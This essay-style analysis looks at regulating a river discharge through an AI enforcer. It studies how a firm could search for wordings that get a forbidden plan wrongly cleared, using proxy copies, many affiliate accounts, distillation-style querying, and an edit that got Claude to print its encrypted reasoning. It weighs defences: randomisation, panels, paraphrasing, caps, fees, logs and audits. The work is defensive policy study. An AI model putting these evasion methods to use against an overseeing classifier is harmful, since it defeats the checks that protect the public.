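Noise does better in the theory of strategic classification, under a condition that rewording doesn't meet. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example in which half the applicants are qualified and the classifier sees one feature, which is high for qualified applicants and low for the rest. An unqualified applicant can fake a high value by giving up half of what acceptance is worth. Every fixed rule then classifies only half of the applicants correctly, because everyone presents a high value if the rule accepts high values.

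Now suppose the classifier accepts every high value and a random half of the low ones. Faking raises an unqualified applicant's chance from 50% to 100%, but that gain exactly equals the cost of faking, so nobody fakes. The classifier is right about all the qualified applicants and half of the others, or 75% overall.

If faking costs a fraction *c* of what acceptance is worth, the classifier has to accept low values with probability 1 − *c* to remove the incentive to fake, and its accuracy is (1 + *c*)/2. Rewording a description costs the plating firm almost nothing. If *c* were 1%, accuracy would be 50.5%, hardly better than a fixed rule. To make rewording pointless, the enforcer would have to give every description nearly the same chance of acceptance, so it would enforce very little.

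The design has another weakness, even where faking is hard. Once everyone is honest because of the random rule, the classifier could get every case right by refusing all low values. Braverman and Garg prove that whenever a random classifier beats the best fixed one, whoever runs it is similarly tempted to abandon it. An official who sees the random draw approve an obviously harmful discharge will want to overrule it, and parties who expect this will go back to faking. Braverman and Garg suggest blurring the information the classifier receives, so that it can apply a fixed rule and still be unpredictable. In their example this also gives 75%. They think institutions would find this easier to stick to than ignoring what they know.

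### Randomness nobody planned

AI systems can give different answers to the same question even when their operators try to prevent it. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, summarized 500 American appeals decided two to one, each in five paragraphs, and asked three models which side should win, 20 times per model for each case. They set the temperature to zero and sent identical text every time. Claude 3.5 gave both answers to 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o to 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 to 50.4%. A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in them; the answers differed in how much weight they gave the same arguments.

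Those models are old, and newer ones vary widely in how often they reverse their verdicts. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had four models compare chatbot answers, repeating each comparison ten times with the version fixed and the temperature at zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 reversed 0.13% of its verdicts on one benchmark, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 reversed between 5% and 10%. Gemini 2.5 Pro reversed about 5% overall, but about 40% on the comparisons where its verdict changed at all. Ayyagari ran everything on Google's cloud and suspects that one cause is rounding differences when servers process requests in batches, but the experiment doesn't test this.

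Legal tasks show a similar range. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three models regraded 15 Thai bar-exam answers three times at temperature zero. Agreement between a model's own gradings, where 1 is perfect, was 0.998 for Claude 4.6 Opus, 0.945 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.877 for GPT-5.4 Pro. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash was inconsistent on 6 of 90 labels in one set of repeated questions about contracts and 9 of 90 in another.

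An operator who wants nearly repeatable rulings can probably get them. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) describes five *decision models*, which return a choice and a probability. When given the same 50 questions twice, four returned the same choice every time and the fifth did so 96% of the time. This supports the assumption that a copy of a fixed enforcer would reliably predict the enforcer's rulings.

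Accidental randomness doesn't protect the river much, because it seems to occur mostly in close cases. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that about 3% of one decision model's verdicts changed over five identical passes, all in cases where the model gave odds close to 50–50. A firm with a copy of the enforcer would look for a wording with better odds. On questions with a clearer answer, the verdicts may not vary at all. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the AI models in law professor Eric Posner's experiments applied the governing rules with complete consistency.

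### Drawing one enforcer from a panel

An authority could instead keep five fixed enforcers and pick one at random for each filing. Suppose each wrongly clears 2% of the rewordings of the plating firm's plan, their errors are independent, and the firm has copies of all five. The firm can then search for a wording that several of them clear.

| Members that clear the wording | Blind tries needed, on average | Chance of clearance if one member rules |
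| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 1 | 10 | 20% |
| At least 2 | 260 | 40% |
| At least 3 | 13,000 | 60% |
| At least 4 | 1.3 million | 80% |
| All 5 | 310 million | 100% |

If each ruling costs two cents and the firm drops each candidate wording after its second refusal, finding one that four of the five members clear costs about $52,000. That is a good investment for a clearance worth $1 million. Finding a wording that all five clear would cost more than $6 million, which is more than the clearance is worth.

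If the authority required all five to agree, the firm would fail on the same figures, because only the bottom row would count as approval. But unanimity involves no randomness. It protects the river by making winning descriptions rare, and it would work just as well if everyone knew how the panel operated.

The protection also depends on the members' errors being independent, and different models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 0.3% of rewordings clear all five members, which is 15% of those that clear any given member. The average search then takes about 330 tries instead of 310 million and costs about $7. Drawing a member at random fails too, because the firm can file a wording that clears all five. An authority should measure the overlap before paying for a panel, by running the same rewordings through all five models.

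Requiring unanimity also blocks more lawful plans. If each member clears a lawful plan 90% of the time and their wrongful refusals are independent, all five clear it only 59% of the time. A simple majority would clear it 99% of the time, but the firm could then find a description that gets cleared in about 13,000 tries, for less than $1,000. A majority vote therefore reduces ordinary mistakes but is a poor defence against this kind of search.

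Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, make the general case for drawing a new classifier for each decision. The best random mixture can't do worse than the best single classifier, because always using one classifier counts as a mixture. They argue that it does strictly better if even the best single classifier makes mistakes and there are at least two equally good ones that people can't game with the same response. They think this is realistic when different classifiers rely on different features. The condition fails if one wording can clear the whole panel.

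Their proof also assumes that people's best response to a classifier is the worst one for the authority. That assumption fits forbidden plans, but a lawful party may need to present its plan in a particular way to avoid a wrongful refusal. If it prepares for one enforcer and draws another, the randomness causes a mistake, which is a version of the price of opacity.

### Rewriting the description first

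If a search has found a wording that happens to get a favorable ruling, the authority can try to remove that advantage by having another model rewrite the description before the enforcer reads it. Kaneko tried this on abstracts that a search had tuned to raise an AI reviewer's score. Paraphrasing the tuned abstracts again before the review removed only part of the inflation. Paraphrasing randomly chosen paragraphs elsewhere in the paper instead had a weaker effect, though it grew as the number of paragraphs rose from one to ten. An authority could rewrite the whole description, so it wouldn't have to guess which passage had been tuned.

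The searches in that experiment weren't designed to get around the paraphrasing. A firm that knows about the defence can rewrite each candidate several times on its own machines and file the one that still passes most often. Adding noise to the reviewer's scores wouldn't have stopped Kaneko's search either, because it already averaged eight reviews of each draft.

The authority can also average, for example by making 20 random rewritings of every description and clearing the plan only if at least 11 of them pass. A plan that passes in every wording would still be cleared. If rewriting removes all of the firm's tuning, a forbidden plan passes on each rewriting 2% of the time and has practically no chance of reaching 11, while a lawful plan that passes 90% of the time is almost certain to reach it. If some of the tuning survives, so that each rewriting of the firm's description passes 40% of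 the time, the firm has a 13% chance of clearance. At 60%, its chance is 76%. Kaneko's partial result doesn't settle how much tuning survives, so an authority would have to measure this using searches designed with the rewriting in mind.

Rewriting can also change the facts. If "may release up to 400 litres" becomes "will release 400 litres", the enforcer rules on a plan the firm didn't file. The authority could show the firm the new versions and let it correct them, but the firm could then put its tuned phrases back in.

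### Treating like cases alike

In 2007 the Virginia Supreme Court removed Judge James Shull, who had decided a custody dispute by tossing a coin. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare unstable models to him. If two firms plan the same discharge and only one gets a clearance because of a random number, the other can fairly ask what it did wrong. Braverman and Garg expect the law may sometimes forbid random classification for this reason, and Geary and Gouk suggest such rules may need rethinking.

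A fixed enforcer doesn't treat like cases alike either. It clears a forbidden plan in one wording and refuses it in another, and a firm that can afford to search will find the wording that passes. A random choice at least doesn't favour the richer firm. Courts also accept some randomness. The Texas patent cases are divided among judges at random, but each judge must still give reasons for the result. Drawing an enforcer from a panel is much closer to this than to Shull's coin, provided each member is competent and explains its rulings.

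The authority can make the draw easier to defend by doing it once for each matter and sealing it. It could generate a secret number in advance, deposit it with a court, and compute the draw from that number and the identity of the pipe and the river. Every later filing about that discharge would get the same draw, so filing one text 20 times would be no better than filing it once. When the court unsealed the number, anyone could check that officials hadn't changed a draw they disliked, which would reduce the temptation that Braverman and Garg describe.

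But two firms with identical plans could still get different draws, and a firm with an unlucky one would need some way to appeal. Firms could also get around a sealed draw by refiling. If the draw has assigned one of five enforcers to the matter, the firm can file five descriptions, each tailored to a different enforcer, and one will win. The authority would therefore also need a limit on refiling and a way to stop the firm from presenting the same discharge as a new matter.

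### Random review

The objection about like cases is much weaker if chance decides only whose filing gets a closer look. Every plan then faces the same rule, and an official who reviews one should reach the result the rule requires. A firm chosen for review is less lucky than one that isn't, but it has no right to a false clearance.

Whether the authority should announce what it will review depends on how severely it can punish. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear 2006) compares school exams to speed traps. If students find learning hard, it is better to tell them exactly what the exam covers, because a small chance of a question on any one topic won't make them study it. Students who learn easily study more when they are told less about what the exam covers.

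Suppose officials can review 10% of filings and always recognize a forbidden plan, and a clearance is worth $1 million. With a penalty of $10 million, a firm with a forbidden plan expects to gain $900,000 and lose $1 million, so unannounced random reviews deter it. If the penalty is only $2 million, the firm expects to come out $700,000 ahead. The authority would then do better to announce that it will review every filing for a summer discharge of copper, if those make up a tenth of all filings. This would deter every forbidden plan in that group but none outside it.

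A large penalty is easy to justify when a firm files a false description, but much harder when the firm told the authority the whole truth and happened to word it luckily. If the worst such a truthful firm faces is a refusal, reviewing 10% of filings lowers its chance of success only from 100% to 90%.

Random review also shows the authority whether parties are searching, with or without penalties. In the earlier example of 900 lawful and 100 forbidden plans, a random sample of 100 clearances would usually contain no false ones if everyone tried once, and about ten if everyone made 200 tries. Officials who reviewed only suspicious-looking filings could miss the difference, because searching selects descriptions that look fine.

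## Limiting, pricing and recording queries

A random draw protects the river only if the plating firm can't keep refiling until it gets a favorable draw. An authority that offers a simulator or advance rulings must also decide how many practice questions to answer and on what terms. It can cap the number of questions, charge for them, check who is asking, keep a log, leave scores and reasons out of its answers, and accept only one filing per matter.

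### A cap on tries

If the authority lets each party test five descriptions before filing, a plating firm that picks its wordings at random has about a 10% chance of finding one that clears, compared with 98% for 200 tries. This limit restricts a guided search even more. Kaneko's search for better-scoring abstracts made 64 queries before it adjusted its first drafts, so a limit of five would have ended it before the first adjustment.

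However, a firm's affiliates can each count as a separate party. If the firm belongs to a group with 40 affiliates, and each spends its five tries on the same discharge, the group has 200 tries and its chance is back to 98%. The firm can also get around the cap by testing descriptions on a proxy first and saving its official tries for those that pass. The table uses the 40% transfer rate from the earlier example and assumes that the descriptions succeed or fail independently.

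| Official tries per party | One firm, random wordings | 40 affiliates, random wordings | One firm, wordings that passed a proxy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2% | 55% | 40% |
| 3 | 6% | 91% | 78% |
| 5 | 10% | 98% | 92% |

Against a firm with a decent proxy, even a cap of one leaves a large risk.

### A fee for each try

Let *V* be the value of a clearance and *q* the chance that the next try wins, given that all earlier ones failed. One more try gains the firm *qV* on average, so a blind search is worth continuing only if

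fee < q × V.

In the river example, *q* is 2% and *V* is $1 million, so the firm will search only if each try costs less than $20,000. Failures don't change this calculation, because each random wording has the same 2% chance. Once the firm starts, it therefore continues until it wins.

The firm may not know whether any wording of its plan would be cleared. In the earlier case, only a quarter of forbidden plans could be cleared, and only with 8% of their wordings, so each refusal makes it more likely that the plan is hopeless. At $5,000 a try, the firm would give up after 20 refusals. Its overall chance of a clearance would be 20%, not much lower than the 25% it could reach if tries were free. A modest fee therefore mostly prevents pointless queries and stops few false clearances.

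The fee has to be higher for a guided searcher, because each query also buys information that improves later tries. It has to be much higher for a firm with a proxy, since a description with a 40% chance of success is worth submitting at any fee up to $400,000.

A firm with a lawful plan has a 90% chance of clearance on each try, so it would pay up to $900,000 for a clearance worth $1 million. A $25,000 fee would turn away blind searchers and keep honest firms, but only if every clearance is worth about $1 million. A family workshop whose harmless plan is worth $20,000 would lose money by paying it. The authority could instead charge 5% of the clearance's value, which would deter any try with less than a 5% chance of success, whatever the firm's size. It would have to estimate that value, which the IRS does crudely by charging smaller taxpayers less.

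Charging only for refusals would cost lawful firms less. The blind searcher's break-even fee would rise only slightly, to about $20,400, but a lawful firm would pay about $2,300 on average before getting clearance, instead of about $22,000 with a $20,000 fee on every try. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has tried something similar against rivals that copy its models by collecting their answers. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that since September 24, 2026, the company has charged for some requests that its safeguards block, to make repeated attempts more expensive. Legitimate users also pay when the safeguards block them by mistake. A public authority would also earn money from its own refusals, which would give applicants a good reason to distrust them.

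### Identity and the single filing

To deal with the affiliates, the authority can check who owns each party and give the whole group one allowance. Anthropic uses an ownership test for a different purpose. According to AppleInsider.ru's *Меня заблокировали в Claude*, since 2025 it has refused service to any organization more than half owned by companies from countries it doesn't serve, because such companies were getting access through foreign subsidiaries.

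Grouping queries by ownership would miss anyone outside the firm who might ask on its behalf. A consultant, a filter supplier or a friendly competitor could submit a description of the same discharge. The authority could instead attach the allowance to the discharge, identified by the pipe, the river and the month, so that everyone asking about it shares the same five queries. The firm could still disguise the discharge in its practice queries by inventing another river, but it would then learn how the enforcer rules on a slightly different text.

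Allowing only one filing per matter stops a searcher from submitting several promising descriptions for real as a last resort. But it is hard to decide what counts as the same matter. A firm that takes the copper out after a refusal has a new plan and should be able to file again. An authority could require any second filing to list what has physically changed, and send it to an official if the list contains only new wording. The official would still have to notice that two smaller pipes carry the same copper as one large one.

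### What a log adds

A permanent log lets anyone reading a filing see the refusals that came before it. With the error rates used so far, a lawful plan is 45 times as likely as a forbidden one to be cleared on the first try. It is only 4.6 times as likely to be refused once and then cleared, and about half as likely to be refused twice and then cleared. Among the 900 lawful and 100 forbidden plans in the earlier example, about 70% of those first cleared on the fourth try are forbidden.

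With a log, the authority may not need a strict cap. It could let parties continue testing but have an official read any filing that follows three refusals. An honest firm whose plan was wrongly refused would then reach a person who could correct the mistake, whereas a cap would turn it away. If a firm was searching for wording that would pass, each failed attempt would make the eventual clearance more suspicious. The IRS gets some of the same information by making taxpayers disclose earlier requests, but a log doesn't depend on anyone's honesty.

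### How many accounts, and how well they stand out

A log is useful only if the authority can tell which queries come from the same party. The best public evidence on this comes from AI companies whose rivals use *distillation*, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this without permission, through more than 16 million exchanges with Claude from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixed distillation queries with ordinary customers' requests, and replaced accounts as Anthropic closed them.

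If 24,000 accounts had five tries each, they would have 120,000 in total. Even if the enforcer cleared only one wording in 50,000, that would give a 91% chance of finding one it clears. A regulator that checks company registrations would be much harder to fool than a website that sells subscriptions, but the case shows that a cap per account achieves little when accounts are easy to get.

Later accusations involve even more traffic. Eastland's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model* describes a letter in which Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges to operators linked to Alibaba, made through almost 25,000 accounts between April and June 2026. Alibaba had no comment. Inc. Russia reports that by September Anthropic was attributing more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, and more than 23 million through 5,400 accounts to Moonshot. The Chinese government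 called the accusations unfounded.

Repetition exposed the copiers. In Anthropic's example, a request to act as an expert data analyst looks harmless on its own but suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Shared payment methods and synchronized timing also linked some accounts. These signs don't show what share of copying goes unnoticed.

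In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimated that new measures had cut the data that copiers collect by around 90 to 99 percent. The figure concerns Claude's written reasoning, the most valuable material for training a rival, so it is weak evidence about someone who only wants a yes or no. It also covers only the copiers that the company identified, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) explains, and Anthropic has not yet faced a highly sophisticated, persistent attempt to get past all the measures together. The measures include account bans, usage caps, charges for blocked queries, a classifier and limits on moving reasoning between accounts, according to the Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Because the company combined them,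 the result doesn't show how much the caps or charges contributed.

A search for a winning description would be harder to detect by volume than a campaign that needs millions of answers. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic often closed accounts within two hours of the start of a campaign, which is fast enough to disrupt one of that size. But a program that sends one query per second makes 7,200 in two hours, and the plating firm needs about 50. A regulator would have better clues than Anthropic, though, because fifty descriptions of copper entering the same river in August share facts even if their wording differs. Nobody seems to have measured how reliably a system can detect such a series, so an authority would have to test this by hiding known searches among ordinary queries.

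### Answers without scores or reasons

The authority can also make each answer less useful. If the AI reviewer in Kaneko's experiment had returned only "accept" or "reject" instead of a score, most rounds would have produced eight rejections and no indication of which draft was closest to acceptance.

With bare rulings, a firm searching for a wording that will get a single forbidden plan approved receives almost no guidance. Every answer before the first approval is a refusal, so the tenth query can depend only on the fact that the first nine failed. The firm could have written the whole list of wordings in advance. The list can still be clever, particularly if the firm used a proxy to help write it.

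The firm can get some guidance by asking about milder plans. If the enforcer clears one wording up to a certain copper concentration and another up to a higher one, the second wording is more persuasive. Finding each limit takes about ten queries by Gaikwad's halving method, so comparing 256 drafts would take about 2,560 queries. The firm would need only 256 if the enforcer revealed its scores. Coarse answers therefore make a cap or a fee more effective. Refusing to rule on hypothetical plans does too, because the firm never intends to make the milder discharges.

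Withholding reasons can take more work than leaving them out. Claude's reasoning reaches software developers in encrypted form, but Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that users could edit the earlier part of a conversation and get Claude to decrypt the reasoning and print it. The company now rejects requests with such edits on its newest models unless the developer agrees to drop the reasoning. Developers who edited conversations for legitimate purposes have had to change their software.

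A regulator that answers only "refused" mainly hurts people with lawful plans. They can't tell whether the problem is the copper, a missing figure for the river's flow, or a mistake by the enforcer. The authority could keep practice answers this brief and give full reasons when it refuses a real filing, since each matter can be filed only once.

### The theory of repeated testing

Statisticians have a precise theory of what happens when someone keeps testing ideas against the same hidden standard. Analysts often set aside part of their data, called a *holdout set*, to check a model built on the rest. The first check is reliable. But if they keep adjusting the model in response to the results, they fit it to accidents of the holdout set, and it looks better than it is.

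*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to reuse the holdout set safely. Its algorithm compares a model's average result on the analyst's own data with its average result on the holdout set. If the two are within a threshold, say one percentage point, the algorithm returns the figure the analyst already had, so the analyst learns only that the two are close. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout figure with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. It also adds noise to the threshold, and it stops answering when the budget runs out.

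The number of safe queries can then grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number of queries that expose a mismatch grows no faster than about the square of that size. Increasing the number of queries from a thousand to a million roughly doubles the data required, and so does allowing four times as many mismatches. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) treats the limit on mismatches as a restriction that a better method should remove.

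*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) addresses a similar problem in machine-learning competitions, where entrants repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. Kaggle, a company that hosts such competitions, limited how often people could submit and how precisely it reported scores. The paper's method instead reports a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats that previous best. Entrants therefore can't see small lucky gains or build on them.

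With *k* submissions and *n* data points, the leaderboard's error is at most on the order of

(log k / n)^(1/3),

and no method can guarantee an error below the order of (log *k* / *n*)^(1/2). The error of Kaggle's method can grow with the square root of *k*. Increasing the submissions from a thousand to a million therefore raises the Ladder's bound by about a quarter, while the square-root formula rises about 32-fold. When Blum and Hardt attacked both leaderboards deliberately, Kaggle's quickly became inaccurate and the Ladder's scores were only slightly off.

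That guarantee assumes one account per entrant. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015) extends it to entrants with *M* accounts, with a bound on the order of (*M* log *k* / *n*)^(1/3). Forty accounts make the bound about 3.4 times as large, and an entrant who opens a new account for every submission learns at least as much as from an ordinary leaderboard. Blum and Hardt also describe a stricter version that keeps one record for each place on the leaderboard instead of one for each team, so extra accounts don't help. Attaching the plating firm's five tries to the discharge applies the same idea.

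These theorems can't be used to calculate how many queries an AI enforcer can safely answer, because they concern errors that arise by chance when a random sample is drawn from a larger population, and that shrink as the sample grows. An enforcer's tendency to overlook dead trout when a description calls them "reduced juvenile density" doesn't come from sampling, and would exist even if nobody had ever sent a query. No number in the river example corresponds to *n*. A statistician can also tolerate a few mismatches before the budget runs out, whereas the plating firm needs only one false clearance. The analogy does support the more general lesson that the danger depends on how much the answers reveal as well as on how many there are.

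### What honest parties lose

A cap of two or three tries does little harm to a party with one lawful plan, according to the earlier figures on retrying. But a careful firm may want to test dozens of plans, with different filters, months and volumes, before it spends money on any of them. An authority should encourage this testing, and a flat cap on queries prevents it. A cap on the number of wordings per plan would allow it, though a firm could then present 399 litres and 400 litres as two plans.

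Logs can also discourage honest questions. A firm that asks about a discharge and then decides against it has done nothing wrong, but its query stays on file, and an official may later read it as evidence of bad intent. The authority could allow the log to be used only for deciding which filings an official reads, and forbid its use as a ground for refusal.

Even a very accurate detector will sometimes flag honest users. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that the false-positive rate of Anthropic's safeguards is below 0.1%. If a regulator's detector wrongly flagged one honest query in a thousand, and each error was independent, a firm that made 50 queries would have about a 5% chance of at least one false alarm. The AppleInsider.ru article describes how its writer lost a paid Claude account over unspecified "unusual activity", then lost the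 appeal in less than three days, still without an explanation. One customer's story can't show whether the company was wrong. But the plating firm can't switch to another regulator the way a customer can switch to another AI company.

### Queries the authority never sees

These controls work only on queries that pass through the authority. Anthropic can close accounts and charge for requests because Claude is available only through Anthropic and the cloud providers it works with. If the enforcer is an open model such as gpt-oss-safeguard, or if its weights have leaked, the plating firm can make 5,000 tries on its own machines. The firm then pays the authority no fee, uses none of its five official tries, and sees every score.

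Caps do help against a firm that has no copy of the enforcer and wants to train a proxy, because they limit the number of rulings it can learn from. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes distillation as producing large gains in some capabilities but not in others. A proxy trained on a few hundred rulings might likewise fail to reproduce the enforcer's rare mistakes. But a firm can also use a commercial model as its proxy without querying the authority.

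Strict limits may push more testing out of the authority's sight. If a firm has 30 honest designs to compare and only five official tries, it has a reason to buy a proxy, which it can then also use to test wordings. The authority might see fewer repeated queries and conclude that searching had declined, because a firm that tested 5,000 drafts on a proxy and filed the best one would look the same in the log as a firm that wrote one honest draft.

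## Checking the conduct and reopening the ruling

If a firm tests descriptions on its own machines, the authority's log won't show it. But the authority can still question the firm before ruling, measure what the firm discharges into the river afterwards, and withdraw a clearance it should not have given. These checks catch different kinds of descriptions that win clearance.

| Winning description | In the river example | What catches it |
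| --- | --- | --- |
| False | Half the true copper concentration | Measuring the discharge |
| True but selective | No mention of low water in August | A duty to disclose every material fact, with loss of the clearance for omitting one |
| True and complete, but reworded | Dead trout as "reduced juvenile density" | A fresh review of the ruling |
| True of a changed plan | The same copper through two smaller pipes | A rule against avoidance, applied to the whole discharge |

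### Questions before the ruling

Before ruling, the enforcer can ask the firm for facts missing from its description, such as the copper concentration, the number of pipes and the river's flow in August. The IRS does something similar when a taxpayer requests a change of accounting method. If it asks for more information, the taxpayer normally has 21 days to answer in writing, with a new declaration under penalties of perjury. If no answer arrives, the IRS closes the case.

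The enforcer's questions shouldn't depend on the firm's description. If a fixed enforcer decides what to ask after reading the description, a firm with a copy of the enforcer can look for the wording that prompts the fewest questions. A standard list of questions for every copper discharge prevents this, because it includes a question about the August flow whether or not the firm mentions low water.

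The authority can also keep the firm's prose away from the enforcer. A separate model would take the firm's measurements, add public data on the river, and write the account that the enforcer reads. If every answer is a measurement, the firm has only one truthful way to fill in the form, so its forbidden plan has a 2% chance of clearance. If choices about units and rounding leave eight truthful versions, each with an independent 2% chance, the chance that at least one would be cleared is 15%, compared with 98% for 200 wordings.

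A form works best when the authority knows in advance which facts matter, but the words "likely to cause significant harm" cover plans that nobody foresaw. A firm with an unusual but lawful plan needs to be able to explain it in free text. That text may influence the model that writes the account, much as some of the tuning in Kaneko's abstracts survived paraphrasing. The model would also copy any false number into its account unless somebody checked the number.

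### Comparing the discharge with the description

An inspector can catch the firm that halved its copper figure by taking a sample. Similarly, IRS examiners who audit a taxpayer with a letter ruling must check whether the taxpayer stated the controlling facts accurately and carried out the transaction substantially as proposed. If the taxpayer misstated or omitted a controlling fact, the IRS revokes the ruling retroactively.

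This makes omissions dangerous even when the enforcer overlooks them. The plating firm may know from its copy that the enforcer's questions never cover low water. But its clearance also has to hold up under review by an examiner who may well ask about it, and the firm has no copy of the examiner on which to test its description.

Revoking a ruling works better for unpaid tax, which the IRS can collect years later, than for a fish kill, which nobody can undo. A river authority would therefore need to take its samples early in the discharge, while it could still stop the rest.

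If the firm filed a complete and truthful rewording, the inspector will find what the firm described, including the reduced juvenile density, and the only error will be in the ruling. The IRS can revoke a ruling that was wrong, but it generally won't do so retroactively if the law hasn't changed, the ruling concerned a proposed transaction, and the taxpayer relied on it in good faith. For a continuing activity, the revocation ordinarily applies only from then on. Reopening the ruling could protect next year's trout if the plating firm discharges every August, but it would come too late for a single release.

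The good-faith condition might exclude some firms that search for a wording the enforcer will approve. A firm that filed its fiftieth wording after its copy of the enforcer refused the first 49 had reason to suspect that its plan was forbidden. But a lawful firm might also reword its plan after an unlucky refusal, so refusals alone don't prove bad faith. The authority would also have to learn about the private tests. It could require every applicant to declare them under penalty of perjury, but it would struggle to catch a firm that lied.

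### Two pipes and the substance of a plan

If the firm changes its plan by filtering out the copper, an inspector only has to confirm that the filter is running. But the inspector would also find everything as described if the firm instead divided the same copper between two smaller pipes. Tax authorities often face plans like this, in which every step is real but the steps together achieve something the law didn't intend.

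American courts look at the substance of a transaction as well as its form. In 2010, Congress wrote one doctrine they use to do this, *economic substance*, into section 7701(o) of the tax code. Where it applies, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from its tax effects, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving tax.

After the 2017 tax reform, the telecommunications group Liberty Global exploited a gap between the effective dates of two provisions, as Davis Polk's *Divided 10th Circuit affirms district court economic substance doctrine* explains. Its multi-step restructuring, called Project Soy, was meant to produce a $2.4 billion deduction, and Bloomberg Government's *Liberty Global $110 Million Tax Plan Fails Substance Test* (2026) reports that the group was seeking a $110 million refund. On April 21, 2026, a federal appeals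 court ruled against the group by two votes to one. Steptoe's *Tenth Circuit Endorses Broad Application of Economic Substance Doctrine* says the court judged Project Soy as a whole, regardless of whether some steps were basic business transactions. A regulator could likewise treat the two pipes as one discharge.

This approach makes the law less predictable. The majority and the dissenting judge disagreed about what the statute means by limiting the doctrine to transactions where it is "relevant", according to Federal Tax Procedure's *Liberty Global's Tax Scam Fails in Tenth Circuit* (2026), which agrees with the majority. Davis Polk says the decision is in tension with a recent Tax Court opinion and gives no meaningful guidance. The stakes are high, since National Law Review's *In Liberty Global, the Tenth Circuit Leaves Taxpayers with an Opinion* (2026) reports a 40% penalty on top of the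 lost deduction.

If the enforcer is the only interpreter, an anti-avoidance rule is one more paragraph in its instructions, and a firm with a copy of the enforcer can search for descriptions that get past that paragraph too. If the paragraph catches 90% of the descriptions that the enforcer would otherwise wrongly clear, the average search costs about $10 instead of $1. A test of purpose is weaker still, because the firm itself supplies the account of its purpose.

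Liberty Global couldn't test Project Soy on the three appeal judges beforehand. An anti-avoidance rule therefore needs an interpreter that parties can't copy, such as a court, an official, or perhaps a second model that the authority keeps secret and uses only on completed conduct.

### Giving the enforcer a different account

IRS examiners who think a ruling is wrong can't overturn it themselves, so they refer it to the office that issues rulings, where someone can reconsider it. A fixed AI enforcer can't reconsider a text it has already ruled on.

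The enforcer could instead read an account by an auditor who watched the discharge but never saw the firm's description. Unlike the firm, the auditor wouldn't have searched for one of the few wordings the enforcer would approve, so if the plan is forbidden, the enforcer has a 98% chance of refusing the auditor's version.

The enforcer also has a 10% chance of refusing a lawful plan, so one refusal isn't enough to justify revoking a clearance. The authority could have three auditors each describe the plan, and revoke the clearance only if the enforcer refuses all three descriptions. If the enforcer's errors are independent, a forbidden plan would lose its clearance 94% of the time and a lawful one 0.1% of the time. This would let the authority correct many false clearances without giving anyone the power to overrule the enforcer. But if the enforcer clears a forbidden plan in every wording,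 only someone with that power can correct the mistake.

Assigning three auditors to every discharge would be expensive, so the authority needs a way to choose which clearances to reopen. The obvious trigger is harm, such as a sharp drop in young trout numbers. The history of vehicle testing in Europe shows the uses and limits of such measurements.

### Cars that passed in the laboratory

Before selling a new car model in the European Union, a manufacturer needs *type approval*, which includes a laboratory test of the model's emissions. Regulators use the laboratory result to judge the car's emissions on the road, much as the AI enforcer uses a description to judge a discharge. The test procedure is public and stays the same for years, so manufacturers can run it privately as often as they like.

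Some carmakers programmed diesel cars to recognize the emissions test. *On-road vehicle emissions measurements show a significant reduction in black carbon* (Ježek Brecelj, Gregorič and colleagues, 2025) describes how these "defeat devices" switched the engine to a cleaner mode in the laboratory. The scandal broke in 2015. *3 Lessons from the diesel emission scandal* (TU Dresden, 2025) says that all manufacturers were implicated in excessive nitrogen oxide emissions, and that for a long time new diesels emitted more of these gases even as the legal limits tightened.

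The EU responded by adding a road test, with portable instruments attached to the car. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, described the timetable (ICCT, 2016). In 2016 the road results were for monitoring only. New models had to stay within 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre by September 2017, and within 1.5 times by January 2020.

The road test seems to have worked. Ježek Brecelj and colleagues followed cars around Slovenia in a vehicle that sampled their exhaust, and found that diesels approved under the new rules emitted 86% less nitrogen oxide than the generation just before. The newest diesels emitted so little that *Detected or not* (Yang, Rushton and Tate, 2025) investigated whether roadside sensors could still measure it reliably. Better exhaust treatment made the reduction possible, but the road test gave manufacturers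 a reason to make the treatment work outside the laboratory.

Carbon dioxide has been harder to deal with. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values*, report that cars registered in 2001 emitted 4% more on the road than in the official test, and cars registered in 2016 emitted 37% more. A constant error in the test would have kept the gap between road and test emissions about the same, so its growth suggests that cars were improving faster in the laboratory than on the road. These figures don't show how much of that growth was deliberate.

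A more realistic laboratory test began replacing the old one in 2017. Since 2021, new cars with engines have also had to carry a device that records their fuel use and distance travelled, and the European Environment Agency publishes the data. Excluding plug-in hybrids, the gap was 18% for cars registered in 2021 and 19% for those registered in 2023. Drivers' fuel logs on a German website give a smaller gap of 11–12%, perhaps because they include few company cars.

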